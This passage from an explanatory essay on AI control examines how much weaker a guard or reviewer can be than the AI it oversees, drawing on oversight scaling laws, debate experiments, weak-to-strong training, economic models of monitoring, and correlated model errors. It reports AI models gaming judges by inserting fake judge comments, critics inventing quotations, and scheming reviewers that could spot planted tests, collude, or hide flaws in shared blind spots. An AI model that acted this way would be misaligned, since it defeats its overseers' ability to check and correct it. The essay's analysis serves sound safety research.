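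Redwood Research's preferred candidate is an AI about as capable as the best human experts. Redwood expects such an AI to be less likely to scheme than a more capable one, and easier to oversee while people are still checking it. The AI might work more than 30 times as fast as a person, so rapid progress would not require a more capable one. It could do the equivalent of years of human research into whether to trust a more capable successor.

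### Research that is wrong but not dishonest

Wentworth objects that the early AI could fail without scheming. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he describes what he considers the most typical route to disaster. A company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks good at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer safely, because that would mean building a superintelligence. The company believes it has solved the problem, builds the superintelligence, and finds out too late that the answer was wrong.

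Control may do nothing to prevent this. Suppose the software company's writer proposes a new method for training honest reviewers. The writer is not trying to plant anything, so the old reviewer has no plot to detect. The staff find the proposal convincing and use the method, but the new reviewer misses the flaws that matter.

Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help either. Wentworth thinks it is easier to find arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem, so the AI is likely to come up with such arguments first. It might also flatter the researchers by telling them that their favourite ideas will work. Even if someone correctly established that the AI was not scheming, the company would still have a wrong answer.

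Adding intermediate generations of AI makes the task longer. The AI just before superintelligence has to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence, the generation before that has to produce an AI that will do so, and so on back to the first. So people have to survive each generation and also get it to solve the alignment problems of the next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, put a similar challenge to Clymer. He imagined a foundation that trains an AI only on the foundation's own writings and whose judges reward essays saying that AI is less dangerous than the foundation thinks. He asked how this could produce an AI that tells the foundation it is wrong. He argued that training can turn an ability to recognise good answers into an ability to produce them, but that if the judges cannot recognise good answers, training teaches the AI to exploit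 their mistakes.

Clymer's response is to train AIs mainly on tasks with known right answers, then add a little scalable oversight, in which weaker judges supervise a more capable AI. The judges' preferences would then have less influence on what the AI learns. But alignment research has few known right answers, so his plan depends on good judgement carrying over from tasks people can mark to tasks they cannot.

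In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Shlegeris called it a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but "very unconvincing" as an argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale is valuable in almost any future. He added that control is not presented as a complete plan.

Shlegeris also separated the problem of getting useful research out of an AI that is trying to sabotage it, which belongs to control, from that of getting it out of an AI that is not scheming. Wentworth's story combines the two, but Shlegeris thinks the second deserves its own study because it probably needs different techniques.

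As Wentworth says, a control researcher can prevent sabotage and still leave the company with bad research. But learning to recognise slop would not necessarily make the company safe from a schemer, because a schemer would put its errors where it expected the checks to be weakest, whereas an AI's honest errors occur wherever it happens to be weak.

About eight months later, Wentworth described the remaining disagreement. He expects scheming in the first transformatively useful AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and he thinks Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither had argued the point at length. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance of disaster from successful scheming by early AIs, but he thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere.

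Redwood Research's essay on deference has since taken up much of Wentworth's problem. Redwood sets scheming aside for most of the essay and asks how to get good work from AIs on confusing questions where nobody can check the answer. It thinks this could be difficult even with almost perfect tests and no scheming. It expects commercial pressure to solve some of the problem, since customers also want AIs that do reliable work. That pressure may be weakest in alignment research, where customers cannot easily tell whether the product is good.

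### What AI research by AI looked like in 2026

Companies are already doing something like the controlled stage of this plan. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. A monitor checked every action by the company's AI agents before it took effect, and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

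The 26% figure shows how much of the work AI can take on, but not how good the research is. The amount matters because the plan needs a great deal of research in a short time. Anthropic got the figure by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A trust chain has to solve a larger version of this problem.

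Most of this effort also goes to work other than safety. In one week in July, according to Mint, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs more thought than computing power. Still, the plan works only if companies direct enough of their AIs' work to alignment. If they use it mainly to make AI more capable, they reach the limit of control sooner and with less alignment work done.

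Claude's research judgement seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, so the result is relevant to whether an AI could direct a project, not only carry out its steps. But people can provide a standard for comparison only where they know what a good next step looks like.

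AI may therefore speed up the work that people can check, but not yet be reliable enough for the work that they can't. If so, companies could reach the limit of control before they have an AI fit to take over the work.

People outside the companies may find it hard to tell how close that limit is. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators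 from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such evaluators could judge whether a company was ready to hand over its safety research to AI, but they would need some way to tell whether the AI's research was right.

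## How much weaker than the AI a controller can be

According to step 1 of the argument, an AI that can use strategies people would not recognise needs a controller about as capable as it is. The largest gap in ability that still allows control determines whether the software company can use a reviewer too weak to scheme, and how large a step each link in a trust chain can take.

The earlier table of writers and reviewers is based on the assumption that a reviewer needs 60% of the writer's ability. Nobody has measured such a percentage, but researchers have measured how often weaker AIs successfully oversee stronger ones.

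### Four games between an AI and its guard

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past a guard. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the AI has rating *H* and the guard has rating *G*, the guard's chance of winning is

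1/(1 + 10ˣ), where *x* = (*H* − *G*)/400

With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. A guard 200 points ahead wins about 76% of games, and a guard 400 points behind wins about 9%.

Each model has a rating for general ability and two ratings in each game, one as the guard and one as the guard's opponent. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues compared general ratings with game ratings to measure how much each side gains from being more able. They express this gain as a slope. A slope of 1 means 100 extra points of general ability bring 100 extra points in the game, and a slope of 0 means they bring none.

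| Game | The guard's task | Who gains from general ability | Guard's success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | The judge gains, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly the killer | Both sides gain, the guards more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a flaw that an AI has hidden in a program | The AI gains much more than the guard | 10.0% |
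| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | The guard gains, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The last column gives the guard's estimated chance of success against an AI 400 points above it in general ability, using a chain of guards where that helps. The 51.7% for debate is much higher than the figures for the other games but barely above chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The low figures for Mafia and wargames show that a favourable slope does not help a guard much if the AI starts far ahead in the game.

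Backdoor code is a small-scale version of the company's own problem, and its slopes are the worst for the guard. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the more able models were better at producing a hidden flaw that worked, but the guards were no more likely to miss a working flaw if a more able model had written it. The more able models' advantage runs out once a model can nearly always write a working flaw, so the 10% figure may be too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic if models stronger than those in the study have learned to write subtler flaws.

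### What a chain of guards adds

Engels and colleagues also calculated how well oversight would work if each AI that a guard successfully oversaw became the next guard, in a chain that fails if oversight fails at any step.

Let *g* be the gap in general ability between the first guard and the final AI, *t* the final AI's lead over the first guard in the task itself, and *n* the number of links. Suppose that both slopes are 1. With equal steps, the first guard faces an AI only *g*/*n* points more able than itself. This AI is *g* − *g*/*n* points below the final AI, so its lead in the task is smaller by the same amount:

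*L* = *t* − *g* + *g*/*n*

At each later link, the guard and the AI have both moved up by *g*/*n* points, so *L* stays the same. The chance that the whole chain holds is therefore the chance for one link, multiplied by itself *n* times:

[1/(1 + 10ˣ)]ⁿ, where *x* = *L*/400

The table shows this for a general gap of 500 points. In the upper half, the final AI starts 300 points ahead of the first guard in the task. In the lower half, the guard starts 500 points ahead, so *t* is −500.

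| Links | AI's lead at each link (*L*) | 10ˣ | Chance for one link | Chance for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 − 500 + 500 = 300 | 5.62 | 1/6.62 = 0.151 | 15% |
| 2 | 300 − 500 + 250 = 50 | 1.33 | 1/2.33 = 0.429 | 0.429² = 18% |
| 3 | 300 − 500 + 167 = −33 | 0.825 | 1/1.825 = 0.548 | 0.548³ = 16% |
| 1 | −500 − 500 + 500 = −500 | 0.0562 | 1/1.0562 = 0.947 | 95% |
| 2 | −500 − 500 + 250 = −750 | 0.0133 | 1/1.0133 = 0.987 | 0.987² = 97.4% |
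| 3 | −500 − 500 + 167 = −833 | 0.0083 | 1/1.0083 = 0.992 | 0.992³ = 97.6% |

Adding links makes each step shorter and safer, but every link has to hold. When the AI starts ahead, a second link raises the chance of success by about three percentage points, and a third reverses part of that gain. Three links cut the chance of failure from about 5% to 2.4% when the guard starts ahead.

Adding links can't reduce the AI's lead at any link below *t* − *g*, its lead over a guard of equal general ability. This is −200 in the upper half of the table, which gives the guard a modest advantage between equals, and −1,000 in the lower half, which gives it a very large one. If the AI would beat an equal guard more often than not, extra links lower the chance of success. With *t* at 700 and *g* at 500, the success rate is 1.7% with one link and 0.5% with two.

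Adding links therefore helps much only where the task already favours the guard. For example, if the AI starts 300 points ahead in the task but 1,500 points ahead in general ability, a single link succeeds 15% of the time, while three links succeed 95% of the time. The chain works because it builds up to guards with nearly the AI's general ability, and a guard that fully matched it would be 1,200 points better than the AI at the task.

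Chains of guards are poorly suited to catching hidden flaws in software, because each increase in ability helps the AI more than the guard. Engels and colleagues find a range in which two links work best for backdoor code, but beyond that range a single link does better. A company whose code is written by a very capable AI could not make up for a weak reviewer by adding reviewers between the two.

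These numbers are rough. Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments in early 2025, largely with models from 2024 or earlier. The general ratings of the weakest and strongest models differed by only 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines. The games were also simple. The hidden flaws only had to get past automated tests and were often obvious to people, and the AIs misbehaved because they were instructed to.

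The chain formula treats the links as independent. If two links each had a 43% chance of holding and always held or failed together, the chain would hold 43% of the time, not the 18% the formula gives. But an AI that passed its check with a small undetected fault might be a worse guard, which would lower the next link's chance of holding.

The calculation also assumes that whatever people do after a successful check leaves them with an AI they can trust. In the backdoor code game, the guard wins by catching the AI planting a flaw, which is a reason to retrain the AI rather than make it the next guard.

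### Human judges who expect the AI to be right

Every trust chain starts with people, so their weaknesses as judges matter. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate helped human judges when the debaters were skilled people, but not when the debater was GPT-4. The judges also started with no strong opinion about the question, whereas someone who checks the work of a very capable AI will usually expect it to be right.

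In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges in that position. They asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an AI model that was right on three questions out of four. They knew that it was usually right, but not always.

On their own, the participants were right 55% of the time. After talking to the AI, they were right 71% of the time, still below the AI's 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its answers. Some participants first read arguments for both answers, which did not significantly improve their accuracy overall but did help when the AI was wrong.

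In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each judged AI answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the AI that had given the answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a controller. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75%, more than the actual score of 74%, and caught none of its mistakes. The company's writer would probably make bad changes far less often than one time in four, so a reviewer who approved everything could have an excellent record until they approved a bad change that mattered.

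Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. They found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the AI did not. That advantage shrinks as AIs learn more.

More effort does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A member of the company's staff could likewise run ten tests on a change, see them all pass, and approve it despite a flaw that only an eleventh test would have exposed.

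### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak judge might instead help people train a stronger AI that they could then use as a controller. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested this by training a strong model on answers from a weaker one. The strong model sometimes did better than the weaker one, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation. It seemed that the strong model already had the relevant knowledge, and that imperfect examples were enough to get it to use that knowledge.

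Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 70% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. A very small model taught one about eight times its size to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the performance gap between the two models. Nine Claude agents recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

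This is impressive, but the agents had help that people would lack with a superhuman AI. They could submit as many attempts as they liked and have them scored against the correct answers. Although the student learned only from its weak teacher, the search for a good way of teaching it relied on someone knowing those answers. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger commercial model, it also gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, and do not regard the result as a fundamental limit.

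Other results from 2026 are similarly promising within limits. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that learns which of the teacher's answers to trust and trains the student only on those. Students trained this way did nearly as well in general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles as students trained on correct answers. The method also worked when each student became the next teacher, with improvements at each stage.

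Some of this success can disappear on new kinds of question. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests models that learn to predict people's preferences. The best weak-to-strong method matched training on correct answers when the test questions resembled the training questions. On new kinds of question, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct answers for those questions. Part of the shortfall comes from the change in questions, which would also affect a model trained on correct answers to the original ones. But a company faces a similar change when it trains a reviewer on flaws its staff understand and wants it to recognise flaws they do not.

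A weak model may be able to teach a stronger one without knowing the answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticised a stronger model's answer and the stronger model revised it. The answers improved, although the weak model did not have to solve the task or give a final verdict.

All these methods rely on the student to make good use of imperfect guidance. An honest model with the relevant knowledge may understand what its teacher meant and ignore the teacher's errors, but a scheming model with the same understanding could behave well only where the teacher could detect bad behavior. Success in these experiments is therefore good evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a strong model that is hiding something.

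### Weak judges with strong critics

Debate is closer to control because an opponent looks for the AI's errors. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate with AI judges and found some evidence that the judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable. However, it did not train the models to debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

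| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 16 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7 to 14 points, depending on instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | No clear gain |
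| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | No clear gain |

The critic helped in the Gemini pair, where the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight, but failed in two pairs with much smaller gaps in ability. The size of the gap alone therefore did not determine whether the critic helped. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims for itself.

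In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts. With one, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had said. This explanation is a hypothesis, because there were only five pairs and the logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, but the company can test it before relying on a weak judge.

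A judge also has to withstand an AI that learns from its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker, unchanging judge accepted its answer. After a while, the model's accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. It had learned tricks such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every answer.

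Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training on the correct answers. The model learned to fool an even weaker judge sooner, but letting the model reply to the critic offset much of this effect.

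The critic was not reliably honest either. In early trials it won almost every debate by impressing the judge with very long arguments, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the answer it was criticising. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The gap in ability was also small, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

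A judge can fail even when it is larger than the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on school mathematics using eight judges, nearly all at least as large as the model in training. The weakest judges ended up accepting about 99% of wrong answers, and even the best accepted around half. The best judge accepted one answer that was correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

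A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was the main factor in how badly it was fooled. In one comparison, the judge with the larger size advantage over the model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge that was more accurate at the start. Wang tested only 12 model-judge pairs and could not formally separate the effect of a judge's accuracy from that of the gap in ability between judge and model.

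It may help to give a weak judge less to judge. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports that ordinary AI judges were less accurate at detecting deception by larger agents. In a different system, the judge only established small facts, such as whether a file existed, and a logic program combined them. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did well in this system at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion. Like a proof checker, the logic program can only check rules that someone has stated.

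### Whether a controller must match the AI

On a strict reading, step 1 is false. A judge that solved one puzzle in eight could usefully assess an AI that solved five in eight. Weaker models can also improve stronger ones by criticising them. A small judge can assess a much larger agent if it has exact rules to apply.

But in the debate experiments, the weak judge had help from a critic as capable as the AI under examination, so the two together were not weak. This fits Carlsmith's more cautious version of the step, in which the ability has to be present somewhere in the controlling group. Unless exact rules are enough to control the AI, the group still needs a capable member, but that member need not have the final say. The company could let a modest model decide and use a powerful one only to point out possible flaws.

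The gap in general ability between a controller and an AI is also a poor guide to whether one can control the other. The same gap was harmless in one task and ruinous in another, depending on how well the judge could tell good work from bad. The company in the earlier example would therefore have to measure the fraction *f* separately for each kind of flaw, and again whenever the writer changed.

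Training the writer on the reviewer's verdicts could also make the reviewer less effective. Judges that were fairly accurate at first became nearly useless after a model was trained against them. If the company rewarded the writer whenever the reviewer approved a change, it would be teaching the writer to get past the reviewer. Keeping the verdicts out of training would avoid this, but a scheming writer could still work out the reviewer's weaknesses by reasoning.

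We can't learn much from this about AIs far beyond human ability. Researchers need to know the right answers to measure how often a judge is wrong, so they use mathematics, code with known tests, and questions that experts have settled. Step 1 is about strategies that no person could recognise, so an experiment that people can mark can't test it. A weak model judging a strong one is also only a stand-in for a person judging a superintelligence. Kenton and colleagues point out that their two models had similar designs and training, and that a person and a superhuman AI might misunderstand each other in quite different ways.

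Extending the trends doesn't settle how much weaker a guard can be, because Engels and colleagues expect the benefits of general ability to level off in any game once players approach perfection, as they do in noughts and crosses. If hiding flaws in software is like this, even a superintelligence could hide them only so well, and a guard able to catch the best-hidden flaw possible could check any writer's code. If spotting flaws levels off first, the writer's advantage would keep growing. Nobody knows which is true, because no model has yet been good enough at either task to show where the limit is.

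## Whether AI controllers can be kept honest without being aligned

Step 4 of the argument allows only two reasons to rely on a capable controller: it has good motives, or a further controller watches it. Some economists have found a third reason in the case of human guards, who may do the job properly because they wouldn't gain by cheating.

### Guards with interests of their own

The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), compares two ancient views. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to put a wife under guard, because nobody could trust the guards either. A character in Plato's *Republic* says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. If Juvenal is right, every guard needs another guard, which is impossible because the supply of guards is finite.

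Hurwicz replies that people enforce many rules, though imperfectly. Some enforcement needs no guard, such as the devices in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some guards have ethical standards that rule out corruption. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they exist but are perhaps rare. For the software company, a proof checker is like the tyre-slashing device and an aligned reviewer is like an intervenor.

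The lecture also describes human guards who are not especially virtuous. Members of one agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. Hurwicz thinks they probably acted out of self-interest, since the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Similarly, a supervisor who wants to win the next election has a reason to keep subordinates honest. The voters need no guard because they are the people the rules protect.

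The company's staff can replace the reviewer, much as voters can replace an official. But voters can usually recover from one corrupt term of office, while the staff might not discover what the reviewer let through until the writer had already used it.

### Paying a monitor to find what the owner has hidden

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, works out when self-interest is enough to keep a monitor honest. A 2010 draft of the article begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills, so she pays Bob to do it. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can report that result without counting.

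Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob can't be sure of his wage unless he counts. Many organisations already do something similar. For example, the US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to the screens of airport baggage inspectors.

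In the formal version, Friday is a worker and Robinson is a monitor who can find out whether Friday worked, at a cost to himself of 1 in effort. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability *μ* and to shirk with probability 1 − *μ*. Robinson gets 1/*μ* if he correctly reports work, 1/(1 − *μ*) if he correctly reports shirking, and nothing if he is wrong. If he looks, he is always right, and his expected pay minus his effort is

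*μ* × 1/*μ* + (1 − *μ*) × 1/(1 − *μ*) − 1 = 1

If Robinson doesn't look and always reports work, he is right with probability *μ*, so he expects *μ* × 1/*μ* = 1. He also expects 1 if he always reports shirking. He is therefore just willing to look, and slightly increasing both payments makes him prefer to. If the owner tells Friday to shirk only 1% of the time, Robinson receives about 1.01 for correctly reporting work and 100 for correctly reporting shirking. Rarer tests waste less of Friday's work but require a larger payment for correctly reporting shirking.

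The owner knows what he told Friday to do, so he can tell whether Robinson is right without watching Friday. The company could do the same by ordering the writer to hide the best flaw it can in a particular change. The staff would then know that the change had a flaw, even if they could never have found it. The tests could then include kinds of flaw that people can't make.

Rahman also proves a general result that seems to answer step 4 directly. One set of payments can keep everyone honest, whatever their aims, if two conditions hold. Each way of disobeying must change the pattern of reports in at least some of the situations the owner can arrange, and there must be a known limit to what anyone could gain by disobeying. An owner who can meet these conditions doesn't need to know or improve a monitor's aims.

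### Which conditions fail when the monitor is an AI

Bob can gain only a limited amount by cheating, and he can't tell when Ann has taken money from the till. An AI reviewer may have more to gain, and it may be able to tell when the AI it reviews has misbehaved.

Suppose that the reviewer gains *G* if it lets a real flaw through and loses *L* if the company catches it passing a planted one. For every real flaw, the company plants *k* others, and the reviewer cannot tell them apart. Letting flaws through is then a bad bet as long as

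*kL* > *G*

With 99 planted flaws for each real one, the reviewer has a reason to be honest unless the gain from hiding a real flaw is more than 99 times the loss from being caught hiding a planted one. If it can recognise 90% of the planted flaws as tests, it can report those and hide only the flaws it doesn't recognise. Those include 9.9 planted flaws for each real one, so the limit falls to 9.9 times the loss. If it recognises 99%, the limit falls to 0.99, and the reviewer benefits from cheating even when the gain is no bigger than the loss.

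Secrecy is therefore very important, and it is getting harder to maintain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra did. The danger is a reviewer that can tell tests from real work, though one that suspected a test every time would always have a reason to behave. Carlsmith suggests creating bad examples by making small changes to real outputs, which would leave a reviewer fewer clues, or having other AIs produce the most convincing ones they can.

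It is also unclear what *L* could be. Rahman's agents want money, and the owner can pay them more or less. The company can retrain or replace its reviewer, but a reviewer that expects a newer model to take over in a few months anyway would lose little. Rahman shows that when payments have an upper limit, the scheme works only if the gain from each kind of cheating is no more than that limit multiplied by how much the cheating changes what the owner sees. Cheating that leaves few traces therefore takes a larger payment to deter.

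A dishonest cashier can gain at most what is in the till, but a reviewer that helped the writer get into the company's servers might expect to gain far more, and nobody knows how much an AI with unknown aims would value that access. The company can reduce *G* by ensuring that no single missed flaw gives access to anything important. This is ordinary option control, and it makes the tests more effective.

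Friday can only work or shirk, but a scheming writer ordered to plant its best flaw could plant a second-rate one and save the best for later. It could also mark the flaws it plants on orders so that the reviewer recognises them. Rahman acknowledges that people can collude in a similar way. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, Robinson can collect his pay without looking. The owner can discourage Friday from giving this information away for free, but with only these two employees he cannot stop Robinson from buying it. Rahman says that a second worker would make it possible to prevent collusion.

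If a third AI prepared the tests, the company would have another controller to trust, because that AI would have to keep the tests secret from the reviewer.

In practice, a developer would probably use tests like these to train the reviewer. Training changes an AI so that it is more likely to give the answers that earned a reward, rather than offering it something it already wants, as Ann does when she pays Bob. If this makes the reviewer care about accurate verdicts, the developer has done a small amount of alignment. For Rahman's approach to keep a reviewer honest without aligning it, the reviewer must already want something that the developer can give or withhold.

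### Guards who can bribe one another

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) examines a chain of guards with no ethical motives. The first guard may accuse someone of a crime, the second may accuse the first of making up the accusation, the third may accuse the second, and so on. Investigating takes effort and sometimes fails. A guard who discovers wrongdoing can take a bribe from the wrongdoer to hide it.

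A simplified example with invented numbers shows why such a chain is expensive. Suppose the fine for making up an accusation is 100. A guard who discovers a made-up accusation must get at least 100 for reporting it, or the guilty guard could pay them to keep quiet and both would be better off. But a reward of 100 also tempts the guard to accuse people without investigating. If the next guard would discover this 90% of the time, the fine for it must be at least 100/0.9, or about 111. The next guard's reward must then be at least 111, and the next fine at least 123. After 50 guards, the minimum fine is about 19,400.

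Strulovici proves that if investigations can fail and rewards have any upper limit, no guard on such a chain will investigate honestly. He takes this to show how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. His proof is the closest result in economics to step 4.

Hurwicz imagines three guards who watch one another in a circle. The first watches a treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The three could agree to share the treasure, and Strulovici thinks the arrangement would be vulnerable to such collusion, partly because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches him.

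The company's chain can end with the staff. If the reviewer reports a flaw and supplies an input that exploits it, the staff can run the program on that input and check the flaw themselves, without another guard. It is harder when the reviewer reports nothing, because the staff cannot easily tell whether it found no flaw or is hiding one.

### What more reviewers add

Instead of a chain, the company could have several reviewers read each change and block it if any of them objects. If three reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws, and their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

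0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. But suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are flaws that every reviewer misses. These make up 5% of all flaws, and they get through however many reviewers there are. Each reviewer also misses another 5% of all flaws, which is 5/95, or about 5.3%, of the flaws that are not in the shared blind spot. If these other misses are independent, the share of flaws that get past *n* reviewers is

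0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)ⁿ

| Reviewers | Flaws missed if all misses are independent | Flaws missed if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The second and third reviewers together make the company 100 times safer in one case and only about twice as safe in the other. Adding reviewers also blocks more sound changes. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound changes, independently of the others, ten reviewers will block about 18% of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

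The 5% figure assumes that flaws occur at random. A scheming writer would look for the reviewers' shared blind spot and put its flaws there. If it succeeded, nearly all of the flaws would get through.

### How similar the mistakes of different models are

The value of extra reviewers therefore depends on how much their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap in hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

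Using models from different companies helped only modestly. In the larger set, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market in which up to 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the applicants, about 20% got no interview. Some of this agreement may not be error, since some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the employers' rankings were far from independent.

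Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how such similarity affects AI judges. Their measure starts from how often two models would agree if their errors were independent. Two reviewers that are each right 90% of the time would both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they would match 82% of the time. In the shared blind spot example, they match about 90.5% of the time. The score is the extra agreement as a share of the most there could be:

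(0.905 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.47

A score of 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means the two models always match. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to give and how confident they are.

Earlier research found that models favour their own output when they act as judges. A common remedy is to use a different model. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough by having nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This was partly because accurate models tend to resemble each other, but after the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every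 judge.

In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). If the company had one Qwen model review another's code, the review might likewise be more favourable than the code deserved.

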